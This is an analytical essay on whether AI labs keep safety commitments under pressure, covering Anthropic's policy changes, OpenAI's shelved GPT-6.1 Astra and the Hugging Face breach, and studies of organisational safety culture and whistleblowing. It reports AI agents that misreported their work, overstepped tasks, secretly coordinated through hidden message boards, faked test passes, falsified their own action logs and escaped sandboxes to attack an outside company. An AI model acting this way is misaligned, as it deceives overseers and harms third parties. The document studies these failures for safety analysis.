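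Anthropic kept part of this promise, to its own disadvantage. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger safeguards against biological weapons before it was certain that the model needed them. The safeguards include filters that also block legitimate work. Dario Amodei says that biologists joke about them and that competitors use them as a selling point against Claude. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It said that few employees could steal a model and that the threats in question didn't depend on theft.

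In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has one column for what the company plans to do whatever others do, and a more demanding one for what the industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one lab paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also told Business Insider it had acted because of heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

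This is the logic of the two-lab race, yet Anthropic concedes in the same passage that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before having to stop anything to keep it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic (2026) added in April that it was still free to pause whenever it thought it should, but every lab already had that freedom.

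Three commitments about competitors remain in an appendix. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the danger is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made that kind of argument, it will delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though not necessarily delay. Anthropic itself judges the evidence in all three cases. One check is that its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must both approve when Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by the risk other labs already pose.

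### Whose rules loosen when a rival is careless

Other labs also made their safeguards depend on their rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones. Meta did this less obviously that month. It counted a danger only if its model would "uniquely enable" it, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could bring Meta's own model below its risk threshold. Anthropic's policy already contained an exception for when rivals were reckless before the 2026 rewrite, which in effect made that exception the normal case.

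A lab acts rationally, at least in the game-theoretic sense, when it matches its rivals' caution and refuses to be the only careful one. But these clauses loosen a lab's precautions more easily than they tighten them. One careless competitor is enough for OpenAI to reconsider its requirements, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay and match its competitors applies only when all the relevant ones have strong protection. If every lab responds to its rivals this way, the least careful lab sets the standard for them all, which Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

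### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

Late in 2026 Anthropic had to apply its new policy, which includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms together improve ninefold in a baseline year, and would improve about 81-fold at double the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the unpublished version of Anthropic's report, but that most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed.

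Anthropic had last revised the definition on 8 July, a week before the date the report covered. The revision excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress doesn't speed up because something else is slowing it. The timing looks convenient. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define. That is believable, since METR's own experts disagreed about a figure so close to two.

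Then, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It could have kept saying that the evidence was uncertain. But it made the disclosure two days before its shares began trading, and companies that hide known risks from investors can face lawsuits, so legal caution explains the disclosure about as well as candour does. The 2023 promise would have required Anthropic to show that it had adequate safeguards or stop, whereas the new policy requires it to publish plans, such as logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for trouble, and to report on their progress.

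Anthropic did slow down a little. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). He said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. In the same essay he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted.

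The delay still went further than Anthropic had led investors to expect. thezvi had concluded from the October prospectus that the company would admit outside evaluators but do nothing else about the pace of AI unless the whole industry did. But the delay was small compared with Anthropic's recent acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if all research had stopped for six weeks, which it didn't, the company would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

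Some of the smaller commitments have gone well. Anthropic now publishes goals, which it says are "not hard commitments", and grades itself on them. One goal, which it could meet without losing customers, was to build a system that finds ways around its biological-weapons filters better than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic finished in October, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

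### Two uses the Pentagon wanted

The clearest case of Anthropic keeping a limit under pressure came two days after it dropped the pause. Its contract with the US defence department, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The department wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its officials said they did not intend to use it in either of the prohibited ways, but that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys. They threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for companies that might let an enemy into military systems.

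Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that AI was not yet reliable enough to operate weapons on its own. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department applied the label, and Anthropic sued. The company was still fighting the label when it went public in November, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*.

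The contract was worth little to a company with annualized revenue of about $14 billion. The label was the serious threat because it could drive away every customer that also worked for the Pentagon. Anthropic's executives told a court that it might cost the company billions of dollars in 2026, and they knew about the threat before they refused. Government pressure can't explain the decision either, since the government was pressing Anthropic to agree.

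Concern for its reputation might explain Anthropic's refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart within days, and hundreds of employees at rival labs publicly supported the company's position. Anthropic has also warned investors that employees who joined for its safety mission could lose trust in management if they think it is falling short. Giving in would therefore have hurt Anthropic too, possibly badly, and Amodei did not need to be indifferent to money to refuse. But he could not have counted on the public's support when he decided, and the limits were already in writing. This case is harder than any other to explain without some attachment to a principle.

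### Models held back

Neither of the best-known decisions to hold back a model followed from a published promise. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the risk of hacking, but its thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, not hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar model. Amodei says Anthropic had models of this class in February and did not sell them generally until June, when its safeguards were stronger. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei estimated that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing this.

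The most serious alternative explanation for the restriction is limited computing power. Mythos was expensive to run, at five times the price of Anthropic's next-best model, and the company was short of chips that spring, so it may not have been able to serve everybody. But a company limited only by computing power would normally sell to the highest bidders, and Anthropic chose its first users for their role in defending software. Fear of blame is harder to separate from concern for safety. A wave of break-ins carried out with Mythos would have brought lawsuits and probably official action, and the government did suspend Mythos's successors for several weeks that summer. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also makes it more interesting, so the restriction was very good publicity.

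Similarly, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it misreported its own work and overstepped its tasks in tests. The model finished more of its tasks than its predecessor but sometimes turned to outside tools when that was unsafe (Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*). OpenAI gave up the launch days before its developer conference, where it would have had the biggest audience for a new model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users" (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

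OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month. As Rai noted, one of its experimental models had got into an Australian health database, and another agent had slipped through a gap in its network restrictions. An assistant that misreports what it has done is also a bad product, and business customers would have found out. OpenAI gave up little in the end, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Finding a fault, fixing it and shipping later is roughly how a safety process ought to work, but this case doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a fault that took two years to fix.

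### The cases side by side

| Promise or choice | When it became costly | What the lab did | Its reason | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: help a safer project near AGI (2018) | Rivals caught up, by 2026 | Left it out of its new principles; kept the charter online | Share AI widely so nobody dominates | Stepping aside would end its business |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for long-term safety (2023) | At once, with chips scarce | Reportedly never delivered it; closed the team | Said it had more to do; moved the work elsewhere | Products came first; the team lost its ally |
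| Google: no AI for weapons (2018) | Defence demand grew | Dropped the pledge in 2025 | Democracies should lead in AI | Government contracts |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards lag (2023) | Competition grew, by 2026 | Replaced it with plans and goals | Pausing alone makes the world less safe | Speed is worth a great deal |
| Anthropic: strong biological safeguards (2023) | From May 2025 | Kept them | Low tolerance for a grave threat | Fear of liability |
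| Anthropic: two limits on military use | February 2026 | Refused to remove them | Democratic values; unreliable weapons | Loyalty of staff and customers |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview (no promise) | April 2026 | Restricted it for about two months | Let defenders go first | Scarce chips; blame; publicity |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra (no published promise) | September 2026 | Shelved it | Missed its safety bar | Recent scandals; a poor product |
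| Anthropic: next model (no binding promise) | November 2026 | Delayed training at least six weeks | Higher safety standard | Scrutiny after METR's findings |

The promises that companies weakened or dropped were mostly open-ended ones that would have slowed them down or closed off a market for years. When companies did hold back, the decision usually affected one model or one customer. Anthropic's biological safeguards are an exception because the company has kept them in place with no end date, but they inconvenience only a minority of users and don't slow development.

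### Did it matter which labs began with safety in mind?

The Pentagon dispute comes closest to a fair comparison of the labs, because the same customer asked several of them for the same thing within weeks. Anthropic, whose founders started it out of concern for safety, refused. xAI accepted the department's terms. It had also missed its own 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework, publishing one about three months late. OpenAI signed a deal hours after the government turned against Anthropic, saying that its contract protected the same two limits. Altman later admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and had the wording on surveillance tightened. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after its staff protested against a military drone project, but withdrew the pledge a year before the dispute.

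Anthropic does look different from the other labs, but OpenAI's record makes it hard to attribute the difference to Anthropic's founding purpose. OpenAI also began with a promise to put humanity first, and when it was young it behaved much as Anthropic does now. In February 2019, three years after its founding, when it had almost no customers, it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and released it in stages over nine months. Anthropic has been under heavy commercial pressure for less time than OpenAI, and has had public shareholders only since November. Its founders also still control it, whereas most of OpenAI's have left. Anthropic's shorter time under pressure, its founders' control and its purpose could each explain the difference, and two labs are too few to separate their effects.

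Counting the cases doesn't help much either. With generous scoring, Anthropic held its position or held back in four of the five cases in the table, and OpenAI did so in one of three. If each outcome were a coin toss, Anthropic would do at least that well and OpenAI at least that badly about one time in eleven. That would be modest evidence of a difference between the companies if the cases were a random sample, but they are the ones that became famous.

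A dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows how much the answer depends on who picks the examples. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that fit poorly with its talk of caution. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, the end of its pause commitment, and a draft bill that would have overridden many state AI laws. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety over the same period, such as limiting Mythos, defying the Pentagon and refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. He said some of Calvin's examples were mistakes and others were ordinary business, and that his own list far outweighed Calvin's. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices, but believes that other considerations, some of them not public, forced several of these decisions. If he is right,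 even a complete list of good decisions would make Anthropic's restraint look more voluntary than it was.

A better test would be a commitment with a date and a condition that others could check. Amodei says that if he is not satisfied with Anthropic's progress on safety and security by January 2027, the company will extend the delay to its next model, but he has not said what would satisfy him.

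## How does pressure to ship affect everyday safety work?

Labs rarely shelve a model or defy a government. Most safety work consists of smaller decisions that nobody announces, such as whether to stop a test after an odd alert or how much computing power to devote to monitoring it. People who study industrial accidents have found that disasters often grow out of such decisions, made by competent staff who believed they were acting responsibly.

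The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that production pressure, the constant push to meet deadlines and save money, gradually makes work less safe. People keep finding slightly quicker ways to do their jobs, and they see the savings at once. Nobody can see how much safety margin they have used up, so this continues until there is an accident.

Small safety breaches that end well can also gradually become the standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for this in her study of the space shuttle Challenger.

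### How careful people launched Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan traced how NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had come to accept a fault in these seals:

1. The design assumed that hot gas would never damage the seals, but on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, it did.
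2. Engineers tested how much damage a seal could take and still work. The damage they had found was within that limit, so they accepted it.
3. The next flights landed safely. When later seals came back with worse damage, engineers compared it with earlier flights and not with the original design.
4. By 1985 seal damage was a familiar item in flight reviews, and it no longer caused much alarm.
5. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold, but they could not prove that the seals would fail. NASA's managers challenged them, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and the shuttle flew.

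Vaughan concluded that nobody had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to the schedule. Pressure had its main effect years earlier, by shaping what counted as an acceptable risk. On the night before Challenger's launch, it also reversed the usual burden of proof, so that engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe rather than safe. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who argued against launching, blamed the managers' choices instead.

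Hot gas had eroded one seal a third of the way through, and NASA had described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry into the Challenger disaster, pointed out that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant that something was wrong.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, but nobody has reported a link between the dismissals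 and his resignation.

Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens its safeguards in response. He called this trial and error and wrote that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He attributed the method to the temperament of people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. Their approach to safety, he wrote, begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise" (Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*).

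The claim about failures is close to true by definition, since a company can only learn from failures if it has some. The severity of the worst possible failure matters more. Robinson thinks an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single nuclear meltdown, yet he says the labs work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than nuclear engineers or airlines (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*).

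Redundancy means having several barriers, so that one failure does not cause an accident. If three barriers each fail one time in a hundred, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. This calculation does not hold for AI agents, because they can search for a way past each barrier and tell one another when they find it. Using as many barriers as a nuclear plant would therefore not make an AI system as safe as the plant.

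Aviation is also an imperfect model, because it learned many of its rules from crashes and its expertise does not remove production pressure. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing had hurried to match a new model from Airbus. Robinson's proposals partly allow for this problem. He wants AI companies to use the safety expertise of other fields, but he also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking, and he wants it before anyone builds much more capable systems.

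OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. It also said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only days before, so the reply had substance. But Robinson was criticising this pattern of stopping after a problem appears. Jan Leike had also complained about priorities when he resigned in 2024. Robinson went further, arguing that the company's way of learning would be dangerous even if its priorities were right. According to Tom's Hardware, he thought changing that from inside was next to impossible at the speed OpenAI was moving.

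### What happened before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, to learn how dangerous the models were. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in a closed environment. Some of the exercises turned out to be impossible.

At OpenAI's invitation, two investigators from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, spent six days at the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages for one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked,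 so that they could fake a pass. Some also learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records they checked.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators admitted that concern about discouraging other labs from inviting outsiders in had affected some drafting decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They could not be sure they would have noticed if it had lied to them (Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026)).

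Their report covers what the agents did but not how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings. The main sources for that are the company itself and journalists. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

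On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service they were using to communicate. The security team blocked one of the agents' routes, rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and let testing resume. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. By 11 July they were inside Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July.

The decision of 27 June looks much like the normalisation of deviance. Models had been cheating on tests for years, usually by simple shortcuts that OpenAI found and fixed, and this could easily have looked like another case. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May, so they could not have become used to that warning. Vaughan used a separate term, structural secrecy, for the way a large organisation's divisions keep information from people who need it, even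 though nobody is hiding it.

OpenAI has been slightly inconsistent about how much blame to accept. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter summary it wrote that they "should have".

### What staff had asked for

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time, and they added no new protections. The employees said other warnings also met with delay or dismissal, according to a New York Times article that the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

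The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and the employees spoke anonymously, though its reporters saw the messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. Hindsight is also a problem, because a company with thousands of employees receives many warnings, and most don't come just before a disaster.

This warning, however, was about the right gap. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. The company later concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

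Monitoring takes computing power, which may help explain why it was missing. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored work uses, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. A team with enough chips for twelve rounds of tests could run only ten if it monitored them all. The team would notice that loss every week, but for months it would have seen no benefit from monitoring.

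### What OpenAI changed

After the breach, OpenAI paused some training, put its largest planned run on hold, and tightened the isolation of its test environments. It also required monitoring whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in training or tests. By November it was monitoring most uses of its models, inside and outside the company (EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*).

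The most interesting change is to the burden of proof. When a severe alert arrives, responders now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Thiokol's engineers would have won their argument under a rule like that. On 27 June, responders would have needed a reason to let the test continue, which it did because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

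In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had broken through the new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review found other cases that nobody had noticed at the time, DT Next reports. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models.

### Can outsiders grade a safety culture?

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or said which AI abilities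 would make it pause development.

The other assessment is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for which eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got a D or just below. No company got above a D on its plans for controlling AI that exceeds human ability. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it had an interest in low grades, but it left the grading to outside experts.

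Neither exercise predicted the events of 2026 very well. OpenAI shared the top grade seven months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Assessors can grade what a company writes and discloses, but they can't see from outside whether anyone switched on the monitors for a particular test. Disclosure also complicates comparisons, because a lab that reports its failures frankly gives critics more to work with than one that keeps quiet. Even so, the missing limits that Stelling and colleagues noticed were a real weakness. Since the breach, OpenAI has been writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

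### When safety depends on persuasion

Where there is no firm rule, people who want more caution have to persuade others. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people who handled ethics at Silicon Valley companies. These employees had to fit their work to their colleagues' beliefs that technology solves problems, that the most talented engineers are the best judges, and that the market limits what a company can do. Concerns made progress when somebody could present them as a technical bug or a business risk, but it was much harder to raise the concern that a product should not exist.

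*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) reports similar difficulties among workers responsible for putting AI ethics into practice. Their companies organised work around product launches, so concerns raised late were seen as obstacles. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and harm is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships these workers relied on to get things done. Raising a problem was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

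These conditions can produce the normalisation of deviance even when everyone still cares about safety. Suppose a safety researcher cannot stop a launch but is on good terms with the manager who can. She can ask for a delay perhaps twice a year before he stops listening, so she saves her requests for the worst cases. She lets the moderate ones through, which makes the next moderate case look normal. Then a reorganisation gives the product to another manager, and she has to build trust all over again.

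OpenAI closed three safety-related teams in 21 months. Patrick Wardle, an outside security analyst, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. He told the Times that his report was neglected until he wrote to friends at the company. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. Some expert testers had said beforehand that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the measurements looked good and users in trials liked it. It began withdrawing the update three days later and admitted that it should have listened to the testers.

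The interview studies are limited because they drew on people who wanted their companies to do more, and they mostly concerned harms such as bias rather than loss of control. Some labs have since given safety staff or directors formal power. For example, OpenAI's four-member safety panel can block a release. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, and nobody had proposed to release anything.

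### The case for releasing early

OpenAI argued for gradual release in 2023, saying that society needs time to adapt to AI and that mistakes do less harm while the models are weak. A lab that kept its models secret until they were perfect might one day release something far more capable than the public had ever seen, with safeguards that only its own staff had tried to break. Users also find faults that testers miss, as when they noticed the flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

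The breach gives this argument some unexpected support. OpenAI found that its agents could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls. It had developed those protections for systems that millions of people use, but left them off its internal tests, partly to see what the models could do without them. Years of releasing products had taught OpenAI a good deal about safeguards, but it did not apply that knowledge where its models were most dangerous.

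Robinson's slogan, "The time for trial and error is over", implies that trial and error was once acceptable, so the two sides may disagree mainly about when to stop. Learning from failures works only if the failures are small enough to recover from. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and that she was not sure there would be another warning in time. This is one expert's impression, but if she is even roughly right, a method that depends on further warnings won't work for much longer.

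### Bad motives, or speed and size?

Some insiders describe a more careful company than Robinson does. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, wrote that safety mattered more there than outsiders might guess. He said that many people worked on practical dangers such as abuse and biological weapons, and that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing. He also wrote that the staff grew from just over 1,000 to more than 3,000 in that year, and that everything breaks when a company grows that fast. He worked on a coding product, not safety, and wrote this a year before the breach. The METR team, which saw the company at its worst moment, found it very forthcoming. OpenAI invited the team back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out.

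Rapid growth is enough to explain some of what went wrong, even if everyone had good intentions. In a company that triples in size in a year, an observation made in May can easily fail to reach the people responding to an outage in July. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its training, which had sometimes rewarded models for finishing a task by unintended means. Such rewards make models more likely to use those means again, much as each safe landing made NASA more willing to fly with damaged seals.

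The executives knew about the two employees' concern and put the release date first, so speed and size don't explain their reply. The reply doesn't show why they made that choice. They may have been thinking of revenue, or of a less careful rival getting ahead. They may even have thought that hurrying was the safe course, since the tests were meant to find out how dangerous the models were. A leader who sincerely believes the company's success protects humanity can feel as much pressure to ship as one who wants to be rich.

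Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models got out of test environments and attacked outside systems, so the fault doesn't lie only with one company's leaders. But according to the Times, OpenAI's models account for the largest known number of worrying incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who often criticises the company, called this "in some sense" an OpenAI-specific problem, but added that the other labs were not much better. Each lab's count also depends on how many tests it runs, how hard it looks for trouble and how much it discloses.

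The pace of work is also a decision. OpenAI slowed down in August, at what it called significant cost, so it could have slowed down in May. It slowed down only after its agents had broken into another company, and that delay is the best evidence for Robinson's view of the culture.

The 30-minute rule will now be subject to the process Vaughan described. Suppose the monitors raise 1,000 severe alerts in a year and only two are real. A responder who dismisses every alert will be right 998 times, will never annoy a colleague by stopping a run needlessly, and will probably grow more confident each month. OpenAI could guard against this by staging fake incidents to see whether staff stop them, and by publishing how many alerts led to a pause.

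## Why do some insiders speak out and others stay silent?

The two OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring before the Hugging Face breach began by emailing the company's executives. When that failed, they told the New York Times on condition of anonymity. Others with the same worry might have resigned, criticised OpenAI openly or let the matter drop.

### Five ways to act on a worry

Insiders who think their lab is taking a dangerous risk, and who want to do something about it, have roughly five options.

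| Option | Who hears about the worry | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and argue | Colleagues and managers | Goodwill, and influence over later decisions |
| Stay and criticise in public | Everyone | Promotion, friendships, possibly the job |
| Resign quietly | Perhaps a few friends | Salary, unvested shares, any say in the work |
| Resign in public | Everyone | All of that, and perhaps jobs at other labs |
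| Disclose confidential information | A regulator, director or journalist | The job, and possibly a lawsuit |

Outsiders rarely hear about arguments inside a lab or quiet resignations, so the well-known cases leave out much of what worried insiders do.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that leaving an organisation can take the place of complaining about it. The people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to go, so it loses its best critics. Loyalty can help by keeping them there long enough to complain. Resigning in public is also a complaint, but a person can do it only once per employer and afterwards no longer sees what the lab is doing.

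### Fairness against loyalty

*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) tests, in five studies, the idea that reporting a wrongdoer sets fairness to everyone against loyalty to one's own group. In the first, 83 people said how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report them, but the correlation was 0.28, so their values explained only about 8 per cent of the variation.

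In one experiment, 142 people wrote short essays on a randomly assigned position, either that justice matters more than loyalty or the reverse. The justice group was more willing to report an offender, averaging 4.98 on a seven-point scale against 4.47 for the loyalty group. The gap between the groups was large when the offender was a relative (4.44 against 3.56) and almost zero when the offender was a stranger. A repeat with 151 people, which presented the essay and the questions as unrelated studies, found a smaller gap.

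The last experiment came closest to real reporting. In it, 157 online workers saw a sloppy piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant, and said whether that person should be barred from future jobs and whether that person had broken the rules. Those who had just written about fairness among workers scored 4.36, and those who had written about loyalty scored 3.72.

The team also asked 135 people to recall a time when they had reported someone they knew, or had decided not to. Fairness played a part in 44 of the 61 accounts of reporting, but in only 4 of the 74 accounts of keeping quiet, where loyalty appeared 36 times. This is the weakest of the five studies, because people often come up with reasons for a choice after making it. The experiments don't have that problem, but they were small, and nobody in them risked a job or a friendship.

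### Fear, doubt and futility

A much larger study, *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019), looked at people who did have jobs to lose. It used a 2010 survey answered by 42,020 US federal employees to compare 1,764 who had seen illegal or wasteful activity and reported it to someone able to act with 1,312 who had seen it and told nobody.

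Concern for people outside the organisation was the strongest predictor of reporting, with each extra point on a five-point scale associated with 32 per cent higher odds. Each extra point of concern about harming colleagues or the agency's reputation was associated with about 12 per cent lower odds, though this association became uncertain once the researchers controlled for how costly and frequent the wrongdoing was. The survey measured these attitudes after the event, so some employees may have come to see themselves as caring because they had spoken up.

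Employees who feared reprisals were less willing to report an imagined case, but fear did not predict whether they had reported a real one. Fear may still deter real reports. Some who reported will have suffered for it and become more afraid, which could hide the effect of fear on those who kept quiet. Employees who cared most about anonymity and protection were less likely to have reported.

Employees who doubted that the problem was serious enough, or that they had enough proof, were also more likely to stay silent. Such doubt probably matters more at an AI lab. Sixty per cent of the federal cases concerned waste, which leaves records, and only 4 per cent concerned a danger to public health or safety. A researcher who fears that a future model will escape control has no comparable evidence.

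Some people stay silent because they don't expect a report to change anything. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which ran the survey, concluded in 2011 that employees cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about how it might treat them for making one. If that holds at AI labs, an executive who answers a warning by citing the release date discourages further warnings, even if nobody is punished.

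Four in five federal employees who reported told only people inside their agency. Of the 359 who went outside it, 272 had also reported internally. Public critics are therefore a small minority of the people who object, and many of them will also have objected in private.

Fear is more prominent in surveys of AI workers. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported an October poll by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent said they had kept quiet in a meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing equity. But the question covered concerns about a product's abilities and accuracy as well as its safety, so the share who kept quiet about danger may be much lower. "AI workers" may also include many people outside the leading labs.

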